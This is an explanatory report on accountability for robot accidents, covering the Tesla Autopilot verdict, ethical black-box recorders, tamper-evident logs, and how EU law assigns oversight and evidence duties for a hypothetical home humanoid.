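Both sides claimed the snapshot helped them. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both arguments can be right. The distances show when the software detected something, but an attentive driver might have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road sooner. The snapshot is therefore much better evidence about the software than about what McGee could have seen.

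Smith told the jury that Tesla had not thought it had the data but later found that it did. He called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He also said Tesla would never have hidden a file that helped its case. That last argument depends on his own reading of the snapshot. The jurors saw a video made from the snapshot and still held Tesla partly responsible.

It is also unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. The engineer thought someone had probably deleted it, but, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Perhaps the deletion removed only one copy, or only the link that staff would have used to find it. The family went without the snapshot for more than five years, but Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, though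 she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. One of their lawyers still believes Tesla withheld it deliberately.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Virginia Business reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had been willing to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused.

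Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers use it on roads it was not meant for and for doing too little to make sure they were paying attention. It is less clear how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial, but someone familiar with the company's thinking told the *Post* that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly.

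Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta. On 9 July several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed one, and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed another, objecting to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to adopt "non-standard" safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. If it isn't, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million on the figures above, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in early August.

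### When the maker holds the record

After an accident, the company with the most to lose may hold the only detailed record of it. Cruise, for example, controlled the fullest video of its 2023 collision. Benavides' family still obtained the crash data because the police had kept the computers, the lawyers were willing to keep looking, and an expert already knew how to read the chips. That expert says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

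A household would probably have none of these advantages. Police are unlikely to seize a robot that has knocked someone over in a kitchen, and the owner may send it back for repair. Anyone renting a NEO would presumably return it to 1X, along with any data stored on it. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an older woman, Rose, whose care robot fails to call for help when she falls. Her family, they write, would be "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer" to find out why. They add that the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate.

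### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, proposed giving robots the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it unethical to use a robot without one. Winfield argues in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one.

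*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a first technical specification, a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One entry identifies the robot, its maker and a person responsible for it. Another summarises what the recorder holds, and the rest contain data from the robot's operation. The table shows how the main types of data apply to the gripper that closed on air and reported success.

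| Data the recorder can store | What it might show about the empty gripper |
|---|---|
| Commanded and actual position of each motor | The fingers closed completely, with nothing between them |
| Camera images | The cup still on the shelf, if the camera was facing it |
| The robot's decisions, with reasons | The software moved on because it had registered a grasp |
| Text commands and replies | What the owner asked for, and what the robot reported |
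| Battery level and Wi-Fi status | Whether the robot had power and a connection |

An investigator can compare these entries with one another. In one sample entry from the draft, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors read differently from the other six, which fits that reason. But a recorded reason is still a self-report, and a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may have no readable reason to record.

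The draft makes nearly all of this optional. Each entry of operational data must include the time and a checksum (a short code for detecting damaged data), but makers can leave out the sensor, motor and decision fields. Some flexibility is necessary because robots have different parts, but under this draft a maker could comply with a recorder that stored almost nothing useful.

The suggested recording rates are also slow. The recorder might log motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds, and user commands as they happen. At those rates, the seven seconds in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian would have produced three or four sets of motor readings and at most one picture. A robot can fall over between two entries. Once full, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, so someone has to secure the data soon after an accident.

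*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) does not specify who may read the recorder's data. Winfield acknowledges that the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and its format. Aviation is an imperfect model. Information gathered in major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to pursue legal claims, so that people will speak openly (Winfield et al., 2020). A similar rule would have stopped Benavides' family from using the snapshot in court. One compromise would be to protect what witnesses tell a safety investigator but give an injured person access to the robot's raw data.

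Someone also has to investigate the accident. Countries have agencies for air accidents, but the same paper leaves open whom a family should call about an accident involving a robot.

### What the mock investigations found

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder by inventing accidents and asking investigators who did not know the script to work out what had happened. In a pilot in April 2022 and a full version that July, a Pepper humanoid wandered about while an injured person lay on the floor. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role both times. In June 2023, another team identified why a toy robot dog had begun to misbehave, in a scenario involving a software virus and a child's attachment to the toy.

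*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most informative account, describing a mock accident in a warehouse in February 2024. A worker, "Paul", wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul later carries on alone, and a box drops on his face. The recorder stored 12 values a second, including elbow positions and signals from muscle sensors on his arms.

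The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log contained no arm movements by the frame during the scuffle, which suggested he had not. But a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, so they had little confidence in this conclusion.

The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded that the frame had lost power. They were right, and the organisers had disconnected it deliberately. But a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the investigators recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

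They also found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to interpret, and wanted software that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing witnesses, so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive but misleading, because it covers only part of what happened.

These exercises are better evidence of the problems investigators have with logs than of how much logs help. Winfield and colleagues did not have a second team investigate the warehouse accident without the log, so nobody knows what that team would have missed. The frame's maker had also helped plan the exercise, and its data was available from the start, whereas getting the data in Benavides took years.

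### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineering body IEEE published a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* uses driverless car crashes to explain the need for it. The cars' simple event recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why, and investigators often depended on companies to share the data voluntarily.

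The standard's general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved. To make that testable, IEEE sets out measurable levels of transparency, and it lists care robots among the systems covered. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a separate set of levels for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

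Separate levels are useful because these people need different things. A robot might answer its owner whenever they ask "Why did you just do that?" but keep no record for an investigator to examine. Another might keep an excellent log that only an engineer could read. A single overall score would hide this difference. With separate levels, a buyer could ask a care-robot maker which level its product reaches for users and which for investigators. A buyer or regulator still has to decide how much transparency a particular robot needs.

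### A log that reveals later changes

Even a detailed log has limited value if its holder can edit it unnoticed. The checksum in the 2022 draft would detect accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing memory chip. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who changed an entry could calculate a new one to match.

A tamper-evident log makes this much harder. It uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

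hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the hash calculation. The example below uses invented three-character codes, although real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, arm lifts pan | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 14:02:12, grip force drops | 7c1 | e90 |
| 3 | 14:02:13, owner presses stop | e90 | 4b6 |

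Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "grip force steady". Its hash changes from e90 to, say, 2da. Entry 3 still contains e90, so the mismatch reveals the edit. To hide it, the editor would have to put 2da into entry 3, which would change entry 3's hash too.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain is consistent again. The protection therefore depends on someone else having a copy of a recent hash. If the robot had sent 4b6 to the owner's phone at 14:03, the owner could show that the rewritten log was not the original. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, so the owner could also give a copy to a neighbour or an insurer without disclosing anything private.

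The method has to allow for a recorder that overwrites old entries. The oldest surviving entry will contain the hash of an entry that has been overwritten, so a checker can verify the chain only from that point on. Entries added after the robot last sent out a hash are also unprotected. If the robot sent one once a day, an afternoon's entries could be lost without anyone being able to prove it. Sending one every minute would leave a much smaller gap.

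A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty sensor reported a steady grip as the pan fell, the false entry would pass every later check. The sample log in the 2022 draft contains what is presumably a copying mistake, which a hash chain would also have preserved. A "Run" command listed between entries timed at 38 and 40 seconds past the minute has a time of 27.1 seconds, the same as an earlier "Halt" command.

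The chain also cannot reveal an event that the robot never recorded. In the fictional case of Rose, the robot did not detect her fall, so the log contains no trace of it. Heartbeat entries would show that the recorder was running at the time, but not that it had captured everything important. Finding what it missed would still require an independent camera or a witness.

A hash would have helped Benavides' family in a limited way. If the police had received the snapshot's hash on the night of the crash, they would have known that a snapshot existed and could have checked any copy Tesla produced against it. But they could not have reconstructed the file from its hash, so they would still have needed Tesla's cooperation or the car's computer.

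### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The most serious objection to a flight recorder in the home is privacy. RoboTIPS researchers, writing for The Next Web (2022), say the recorder may hold voice, visual or even brainwave data, depending on the robot. The draft standard allows for sound clips and camera images. An image in its sample log is 307,200 bytes. At one image every 10 seconds, a robot would record about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold more than three weeks of pictures from inside someone's home.

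An accident investigator rarely needs three weeks of pictures. The same card could store ten images a second, with the recorder continually erasing anything more than an hour old. An hour of images would take up about 11 gigabytes. This would give a much better view of an accident and keep far less of the household's life. The robot could save the hour permanently after a hard impact or an emergency stop. It would also need a button for saving the images manually, because it would not save them automatically if it failed to detect a fall.

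The pictures could stay on the robot, encrypted so that opening them requires two keys, one held by the owner and the other by an independent investigator. The maker would have neither key. Guests would still have reason to object, since nobody would have asked their permission to record them.

These figures also suggest that storage is a minor part of the cost. A maker would probably spend more on a casing that survives fire and water, on connecting the recorder to every part of the robot, and on keeping intruders out. The draft permits a cheaper version that runs as software on the robot's existing computer, but it would be less trustworthy because a fault or intruder affecting that computer could affect the recorder too.

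Makers can reasonably object that detailed logs reveal how their robots work. Boston Dynamics encrypts Spot's service logs for that reason. But a record of motor positions, commands and camera images reveals little about a robot's design that a competitor couldn't learn by buying one and filming it. The activations of its neural network could reveal much more, but an investigator wouldn't need them to establish that an arm had dropped a pan. Makers could show more sensitive data to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement. During their lawsuit, Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on terms for an outside expert to search the Autopilot computer.

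Voluntary adoption seems to have been slow. Tribonix, which makes the exoskeleton, worked with the researchers on a recorder for the 2024 exercise. RoboTIPS' news for early 2025 covers a conference poster and a finalist place for a research award, with no mention of a commercial robot carrying the recorder. Some makers may keep similar logs under another name, but an owner would need to know who can read them and whether anyone outside the company could detect changes to them.

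## European law applied to one home robot

A company that voluntarily fits a flight recorder to its robot can choose what data to store and who can read it, but European law is starting to remove some of that choice. This section applies the law to a hypothetical humanoid robot that goes on sale in the European Union in June 2027. A learned policy moves the robot's arms. The robot works on its own most of the time, but the maker's staff can take control in booked sessions. One buyer, Marta, lives alone and wants help in her kitchen. Another is a care home with 40 residents.

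Four European laws matter most for a home robot. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for the robot's design. The AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Data Act gives users access to data from connected products, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injuries and the evidence a maker has to produce.

These rules start to apply at different times. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and changed some of the dates.

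| Date | What starts to apply | Robot sold in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2026 | Data Act's design duty | Covered |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive | Covered |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Covered, unless it is a household appliance |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition | Sold too early |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements for machinery | Probably sold too early |

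### A machine or a household appliance

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. If Marta's humanoid also counts as a household appliance, the Machinery Regulation does not apply to it.

The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoids generally count as machinery, and at least one maker has acted on that view. Van der Hoeven reports in *AiMOGA Humanoid Robot Receives CE Certification for Hardware and Software* that AiMOGA says its humanoid Mornine holds certificates under both the older Machinery Directive and the radio rules. That shows what a cautious company does, but a court could still decide that humanoids aren't machinery. A robot vacuum is plainly a household appliance, and a maker could argue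 that a humanoid that vacuums and folds towels is just a more capable appliance. Restricting the robot to personal, domestic use, as 1X does in NEO's pre-order terms, would help that argument, though selling the same model to a care home would undermine it.

If Marta's robot were classed as a household appliance, it would need neither the remote supervision function nor the safety logs that the Machinery Regulation requires. It would probably also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because under the Omnibus an outside assessment that concerns only radio spectrum or interference does not make a product high-risk. General product safety law would still apply, but it is far less specific about robots.

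### When the robot's AI is high-risk

If SKW Schwarz is right that both robots are machinery, their AI is high-risk when two conditions are met. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product's safety.

The first condition is easy to meet. The European Union's amended definition covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and also one whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The definition therefore probably covers a control policy that moves a metal arm near someone's head, but not a language model that suggests recipes.

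The second condition depends on a list in the Machinery Regulation. The list includes machines that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that makers of such machines must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The notified body assesses only the learned safety system, so the rest of the robot may never get an outside check.

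A home robot's maker has a good reason to use machine learning for safety. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work inside a protected enclosure or to be able to detect people, pets and other obstacles. Enclosing the robot's work area in Marta's kitchen would be impractical, so the robot has to detect Marta and her cat, and a camera with a learned model is an obvious way to do it.

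| How the robot avoids hurting people | Is its AI high-risk? |
|---|---|
| A model that keeps learning in the home detects people and stops the arms | Almost certainly |
| A model that the maker trained and then froze does the same | Unclear |
| Force limits and conventional sensors stop the arms, and the learned policy only chooses movements | Probably not |

The middle row is unclear because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A frozen model no longer changes, but it got its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that may settle this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, the first four chapters of the Commission's guide cover cyber-safety, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The explanations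 of AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines, which a home-robot maker needs most, are unfinished.

A maker could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing the design in the last row. That may well be good engineering, because engineers can test a force limit more thoroughly than a neural network. But a force limit won't stop a robot from leaving a pan on a hot stove, and the high-risk rules wouldn't cover the learned policy that caused the mistake.

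### What the AI Act's articles require

Three articles of the AI Act deal directly with oversight.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help identify dangerous situations, let the maker follow the system after sale and let its user monitor it.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. They have to be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
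- Article 26 applies to the "deployer", the person or organisation using the system. A deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. It also has to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Articles 12 and 14 mostly concern design. A robot can have a clear display, a good log and a working stop button without anybody watching the robot. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Article 14 provides some epistemic access and causal power, but only Article 26 assigns a person to use them.

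None of the three applies directly to a robot that is high-risk only as machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex to which most of the Act does not apply. The stated reason is to spare makers overlapping requirements under two laws. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, also concludes that the move exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

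The Commission has to introduce new machinery requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect include the articles on logs and human oversight, and the maker's duties to manage quality, store logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, but not Article 26.

A robot sold in June 2027 will probably reach its buyer before those requirements apply. A product normally has to meet the safety rules in force when its maker puts it on the market, so Marta's robot would not need a better log in 2028 just because newer robots had one.

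### Why nobody in Marta's home has to watch

Even if Article 26 applied to the robot, Marta would have no duties under it, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using an AI system in a "personal non-professional activity". She can start the robot, go to work and ignore every alert without breaching the Act. Her guests would have no duties under Article 26 either, because they are not using the robot.

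There are sensible reasons for this exemption. Article 26 suits organisations that can train staff and write procedures. Few people would buy a home robot if the law required them to supervise it, and that duty would be hard to enforce without inspecting homes. But the exemption leaves the person best placed to watch the robot with no duty to do so under the AI Act.

The exemption depends on what Marta does with the robot. If she runs a nursery at home and uses it to tidy up around the children, her activity is professional and she could be a deployer. If she only looks after her grandchildren, she is not a deployer, though the danger to a toddler is about the same.

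National liability law may still apply. A court could find Marta negligent if she left a robot frying food next to a toddler. But her duty would come from general rules about taking care, and she might learn what it required only after an accident.

The maker has the clearest continuing responsibility. The 2028 requirements will have to include monitoring after sale, but this means collecting and analysing evidence about how a product performs, not watching each one at work. The maker could learn from it that one robot in a thousand drops pans, but nobody would learn that Marta's had just dropped hers. Makers may also collect more telemetry as a result, so the household could have less privacy and still have nobody monitoring its robot.

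### What changes in a care home

The care home uses the robot professionally, so it meets the definition of a deployer. Before the Omnibus, it would have expected Article 26 to require it to assign trained staff to a high-risk robot and monitor the robot. If the robot is high-risk only as machinery, the care home no longer has these duties, and the Commission does not have to include them in its new requirements.

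Article 26 could apply after all in two likely ways. If the maker sells the robot for a medical purpose, it may also be a medical device, and the AI Act will still apply directly to high-risk medical devices from August 2028. Or the robot might recognise residents' emotions from their faces, which is one of the high-risk uses the Act lists separately. The rules for those uses start on 2 December 2027.

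The robot's June 2027 launch comes before the December deadline. Under the European Union's transitional rule, a maker that has lawfully sold at least one robot of a given type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A care home that bought an unchanged emotion-reading robot in 2028 or 2029 would then have no duties under Article 26. But if the maker intends a system for public authorities, the maker and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. This could include a care home run by a city.

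Other laws fill part of the gap. European work-safety rules require employers to make work equipment safe and train staff to use it, though they mainly protect workers. National care law may require a care home to supervise its residents, whether or not a robot is present. The Machinery Regulation also lets member states set rules to protect people while a machine is in use. A government could therefore require care homes to assign someone to each working robot, as long as the rule did not require changes to the robot that conflict with the regulation.

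### Supervision from a distance

The Machinery Regulation does address remote supervision, but as a feature of the machine. The European Union defines a supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. An autonomous mobile machine must have one "where relevant", and it has to work as follows:

1. It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
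2. It alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
3. It lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and nothing else.
4. It allows those actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
5. If the function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

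For Marta, the function would probably be part of the phone app. The regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising the machine, but does not oblige anyone in a household to take the role. The function could be active while the phone is in her bag, because the regulation requires only that surveillance be possible. It also requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which is sensible given what Bainbridge found about people who watch reliable machines.

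A "complete and accurate view" is an ambitious standard for a robot that reports on itself. If its camera doesn't detect the cat, the app probably won't show it. The standard also covers the robot's movement and safety, not the results of its work, so a robot could meet it and still tell Marta it had put away a cup that was actually on the floor.

The condition about seeing the robot reduces privacy, because video of the kitchen has to reach whoever supervises from outside. If Marta supervises, the video could go to her phone alone, but if the maker's staff do, they have to look into her home before they can restart the robot. Read literally, the condition even prevents a remote stop when the camera is blocked, which can hardly be what the drafters wanted. The emergency stop on the robot has to work at all times, but only someone beside the robot can press it.

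The requirement that the robot must not work without the function could also affect owners who keep a robot offline to protect their data. A maker could let the app connect over the home network without an outside server, or it could cite the requirement as a reason for a permanent internet connection. The words "where relevant" leave makers some room to decide, at least until the guide covers the subject.

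Supervision covers only stopping the robot, starting it or moving it to safety. Booked sessions go further, because the employee also uses the robot for tasks such as folding a towel. An employee who steers the robot from a headset fits the regulation's definition of a driver. The robot must then stop by itself if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no confirming signal within a set time. While the employee is in control, Marta must be able to stop the robot but not steer it, because using one control position must disable the controls at all others, except the stop controls.

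### Two safety logs that the owner cannot demand

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of record. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic must record the safety-related decisions of software that ensures a safety function, and keep this data for one year after collecting it. Machinery in general must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload.

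Suppose the robot turns from the stove and hits a visiting neighbour. The first record should show whether the software detected him and what it decided to do. In the Cruise collision, a comparable record would have shown that the software judged the woman to be at the car's side. The second record should show whether the maker had changed the safety software the week before.

Neither record has to cover ordinary chores. "Grasp succeeded" is not a safety decision, so a robot could repeatedly report false successes that never appear in the compulsory logs. Dangerous errors could also go unrecorded, because if the robot's policy wrongly marks the stove as turned off and no safety function checks the stove, the regulation does not clearly require a record of that decision.

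Both records exist "exclusively" to show a competent national authority, after it makes a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. The regulation gives Marta, her neighbour and the neighbour's lawyer no right to see them. They could report the accident to the authority and hope it requests the records, but the authority would be checking whether the robot met the requirements, not helping someone win a lawsuit.

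Safety logs can reveal where people were in a home, so it makes sense that the restriction stops the maker from using them for product development. It is less clear whether "exclusively" also prevents a court from ordering the maker to hand them over. The word probably limits only why the law makes companies keep the logs, which would leave a court free to demand existing logs as relevant evidence, but a maker with a damaging log would have every reason to argue otherwise.

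Two requirements help Marta directly. The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times, so she can note the version before and after an update. Its design must also let users test the safety functions where applicable, with test procedures where appropriate. For example, she could walk towards the robot to see whether it stops, which is a better check than relying on a written description.

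### The data Marta can ask for

Under the Data Act, Marta is a user because she owns the robot, and she would also be one if she rented it. Makers have to design products put on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access the product's data by default, free and in a machine-readable format. Where relevant and technically feasible, Marta should be able to get the data directly. If she can't, the company holding it has to provide what is readily available when she asks. She can also have it sent to someone else, such as a repairer or an independent expert.

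The seller has to tell the buyer, before the sale, what kind of data the robot will generate, roughly how much, where it will be stored and for how long. That information would have been useful to an owner of Unitree's G1 in 2025, when Mayoral-Vilches had to intercept the robot's messages to find out what it sent.

The Act covers raw data and data that the product has processed enough to make it usable, such as a temperature or a speed. It leaves out information that a company infers from the data with its own complex algorithms. For the gripper that closes on air, the division might look like this:

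| Data | Could Marta get it? |
|---|---|
| Finger positions and motor currents | Yes, if the maker designed the robot so that someone can retrieve them |
| Camera images of the shelf | Uncertain, because the Act treats audiovisual content separately and guests have privacy rights |
| The entry "grasp succeeded" | Uncertain, because it could count as a recorded status or as an inference |
| A failure detector's score | Probably not |
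| The policy's activations | Probably not |

The finger positions alone could show that the gripper was empty, so the exclusion is less of an obstacle to establishing what happened than it seems. To find out why the software registered a success, an expert would need the data in the last two rows, which the Act helps least in obtaining.

The Act also gives access only to data that the maker chose to make retrievable. If the robot overwrites its finger positions every second and sends them nowhere, the maker does not have to start storing them for Marta. A maker can insist on protection for trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them. The smallest companies are largely exempt, which could matter in a market with many start-ups.

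In the care home, the user is the organisation that bought or rented the robot, not a resident whom it films or lifts every day. Residents can ask for their personal data under privacy law, but that data might not include the robot's joint positions when it dropped someone.

### Evidence after an injury

Suppose the accident in Marta's kitchen happens on 1 March 2028 and breaks the neighbour's wrist. The Product Liability Directive lets him claim compensation even though he did not buy the robot and has no contract with its maker. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the directive as one of five European frameworks that apply to makers of consumer robots. Each member state has to put the directive into its national law, so details will vary.

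He has to prove that he was injured, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court has to protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, so unlabelled numbers might not be enough.

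The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that it was ordered to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

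In Benavides v. Tesla, the judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the collision snapshot on purpose. The European presumption does not require proof that a company hid evidence deliberately, so a company that loses track of a file has a strong reason to look for it properly. But the rule is weaker if the file no longer exists, because a maker can argue that erased evidence is not at its disposal.

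The compulsory log of the robot's safety decisions has to be kept only until 1 March 2029. The neighbour generally has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. If he waits until 2030, the maker may have lawfully deleted the most useful record. He would do better to write to the maker within days of the accident and ask it to preserve everything, while Marta requests her own data. A much simpler rule would automatically suspend deletion after any reported injury.

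The directive also fits some accidents better than others, because it covers defective products, including their software. If a remote employee swung the robot's arm into the neighbour, the maker might say that the robot worked perfectly and the employee made a mistake. The neighbour could still sue under national negligence rules, but without the directive's presumptions. The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

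### What industry and consumer groups want

Machinery makers mostly worry about having too many rules at once. According to its minutes, the European Commission received requests in many position papers to delay the Machinery Regulation's cyber-safety provisions until they could be aligned with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products. The provisions are in two sections of the regulation, one of which also contains both logging duties, so delaying that whole section would have postponed those duties too. The Commission replied in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay, but a manufacturers' representative still suggested having a "Plan B".

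Their concern about timing is reasonable. The main technical standard for these provisions was due in October 2026, leaving makers only three months to redesign a robot before the rules apply. Makers can start without a standard, but an outside body may then have to assess the product. The case for moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope is also fair for design, because proving the same safety function twice would help nobody. But it does not explain why the care home's duties had to be removed along with the duplicate paperwork.

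Consumer groups have concentrated on what injured people have to prove. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argued during the liability reform for reversing the burden of proof, so that the maker would have to prove its product was not defective. The directive does not go that far. The neighbour has to make a plausible case before he gets any of the maker's data, whereas under BEUC's proposal the maker would have had to explain the accident from the start.

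The least noticed gap may be in accident statistics. The Commission decides which machines need an outside assessment partly from data on the harm they have caused. The Machinery Regulation names the European Injury Database, which includes accidents outside work, as a source for this data. But the database's structure proved incompatible, so the study by the Commission's contractor relies mainly on workplace accidents. Stakeholders at the April meeting stressed the need to separate workplace accidents from others and to establish whether the machine was at fault.

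*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024), a law-review article, observes that robots are moving from factories into everyday surroundings, but the accident statistics do not yet cover them there. Member states must supply accident data every five years, with the next set due in July 2030. If home humanoids start injuring people in 2027, the evidence could take three years to reach Brussels and might not fit the database.

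### Who has which duty, and who may see the evidence

The table assumes that the robot is machinery and has no medical or emotion-recognition function.

| Duty | Who has it | Who may see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a supervisory function, where relevant | Maker | Whoever supervises the robot |
| Watch the robot in a private home | Nobody, under these four laws | Nobody has to keep any |
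| Watch the robot in a care home | Nobody under the AI Act; possibly the care home under work-safety or care law | The care home, and inspectors where national law allows |
| Record safety decisions and keep them for one year | Maker, through the robot's design | A national authority, on reasoned request; possibly a court |
| Log interventions and safety software for five years | Maker, through the robot's design | A national authority, on reasoned request; possibly a court |
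| Identify the installed safety software | Maker, through the robot's design | The owner, at any time |
| Monitor high-risk models after sale and report serious incidents, by August 2028 | Maker | Depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt |
| Give access to product data | Maker, or another company that holds the data | The user and anyone the user chooses, without inferred data |
| Disclose relevant evidence after an injury | Maker, or another company being sued | The injured person, through a court |

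## China's draft standards and the American reliance on general law

China has no binding safety standards for humanoid robots yet, but its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants to write nine. The United States has no federal safety law specific to home robots. It relies on general laws about dangerous products, misleading claims and personal data, most of which apply after something has gone wrong.

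### What the Chinese ministry has proposed

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start planned projects for nine mandatory national standards. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) correctly describes a proposal that is neither final nor in force, though some press accounts call the nine items draft standards.

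If the projects go ahead, there should be another chance to comment. When the Standardization Administration of China approved plans for 29 other mandatory standards this year, it told the ministries in charge to draft the texts, consult on them and arrange a technical review (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). Each humanoid standard would take 18 months to develop, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If work began in January 2027, it would finish around July 2028, and makers would probably get some time to comply after that.

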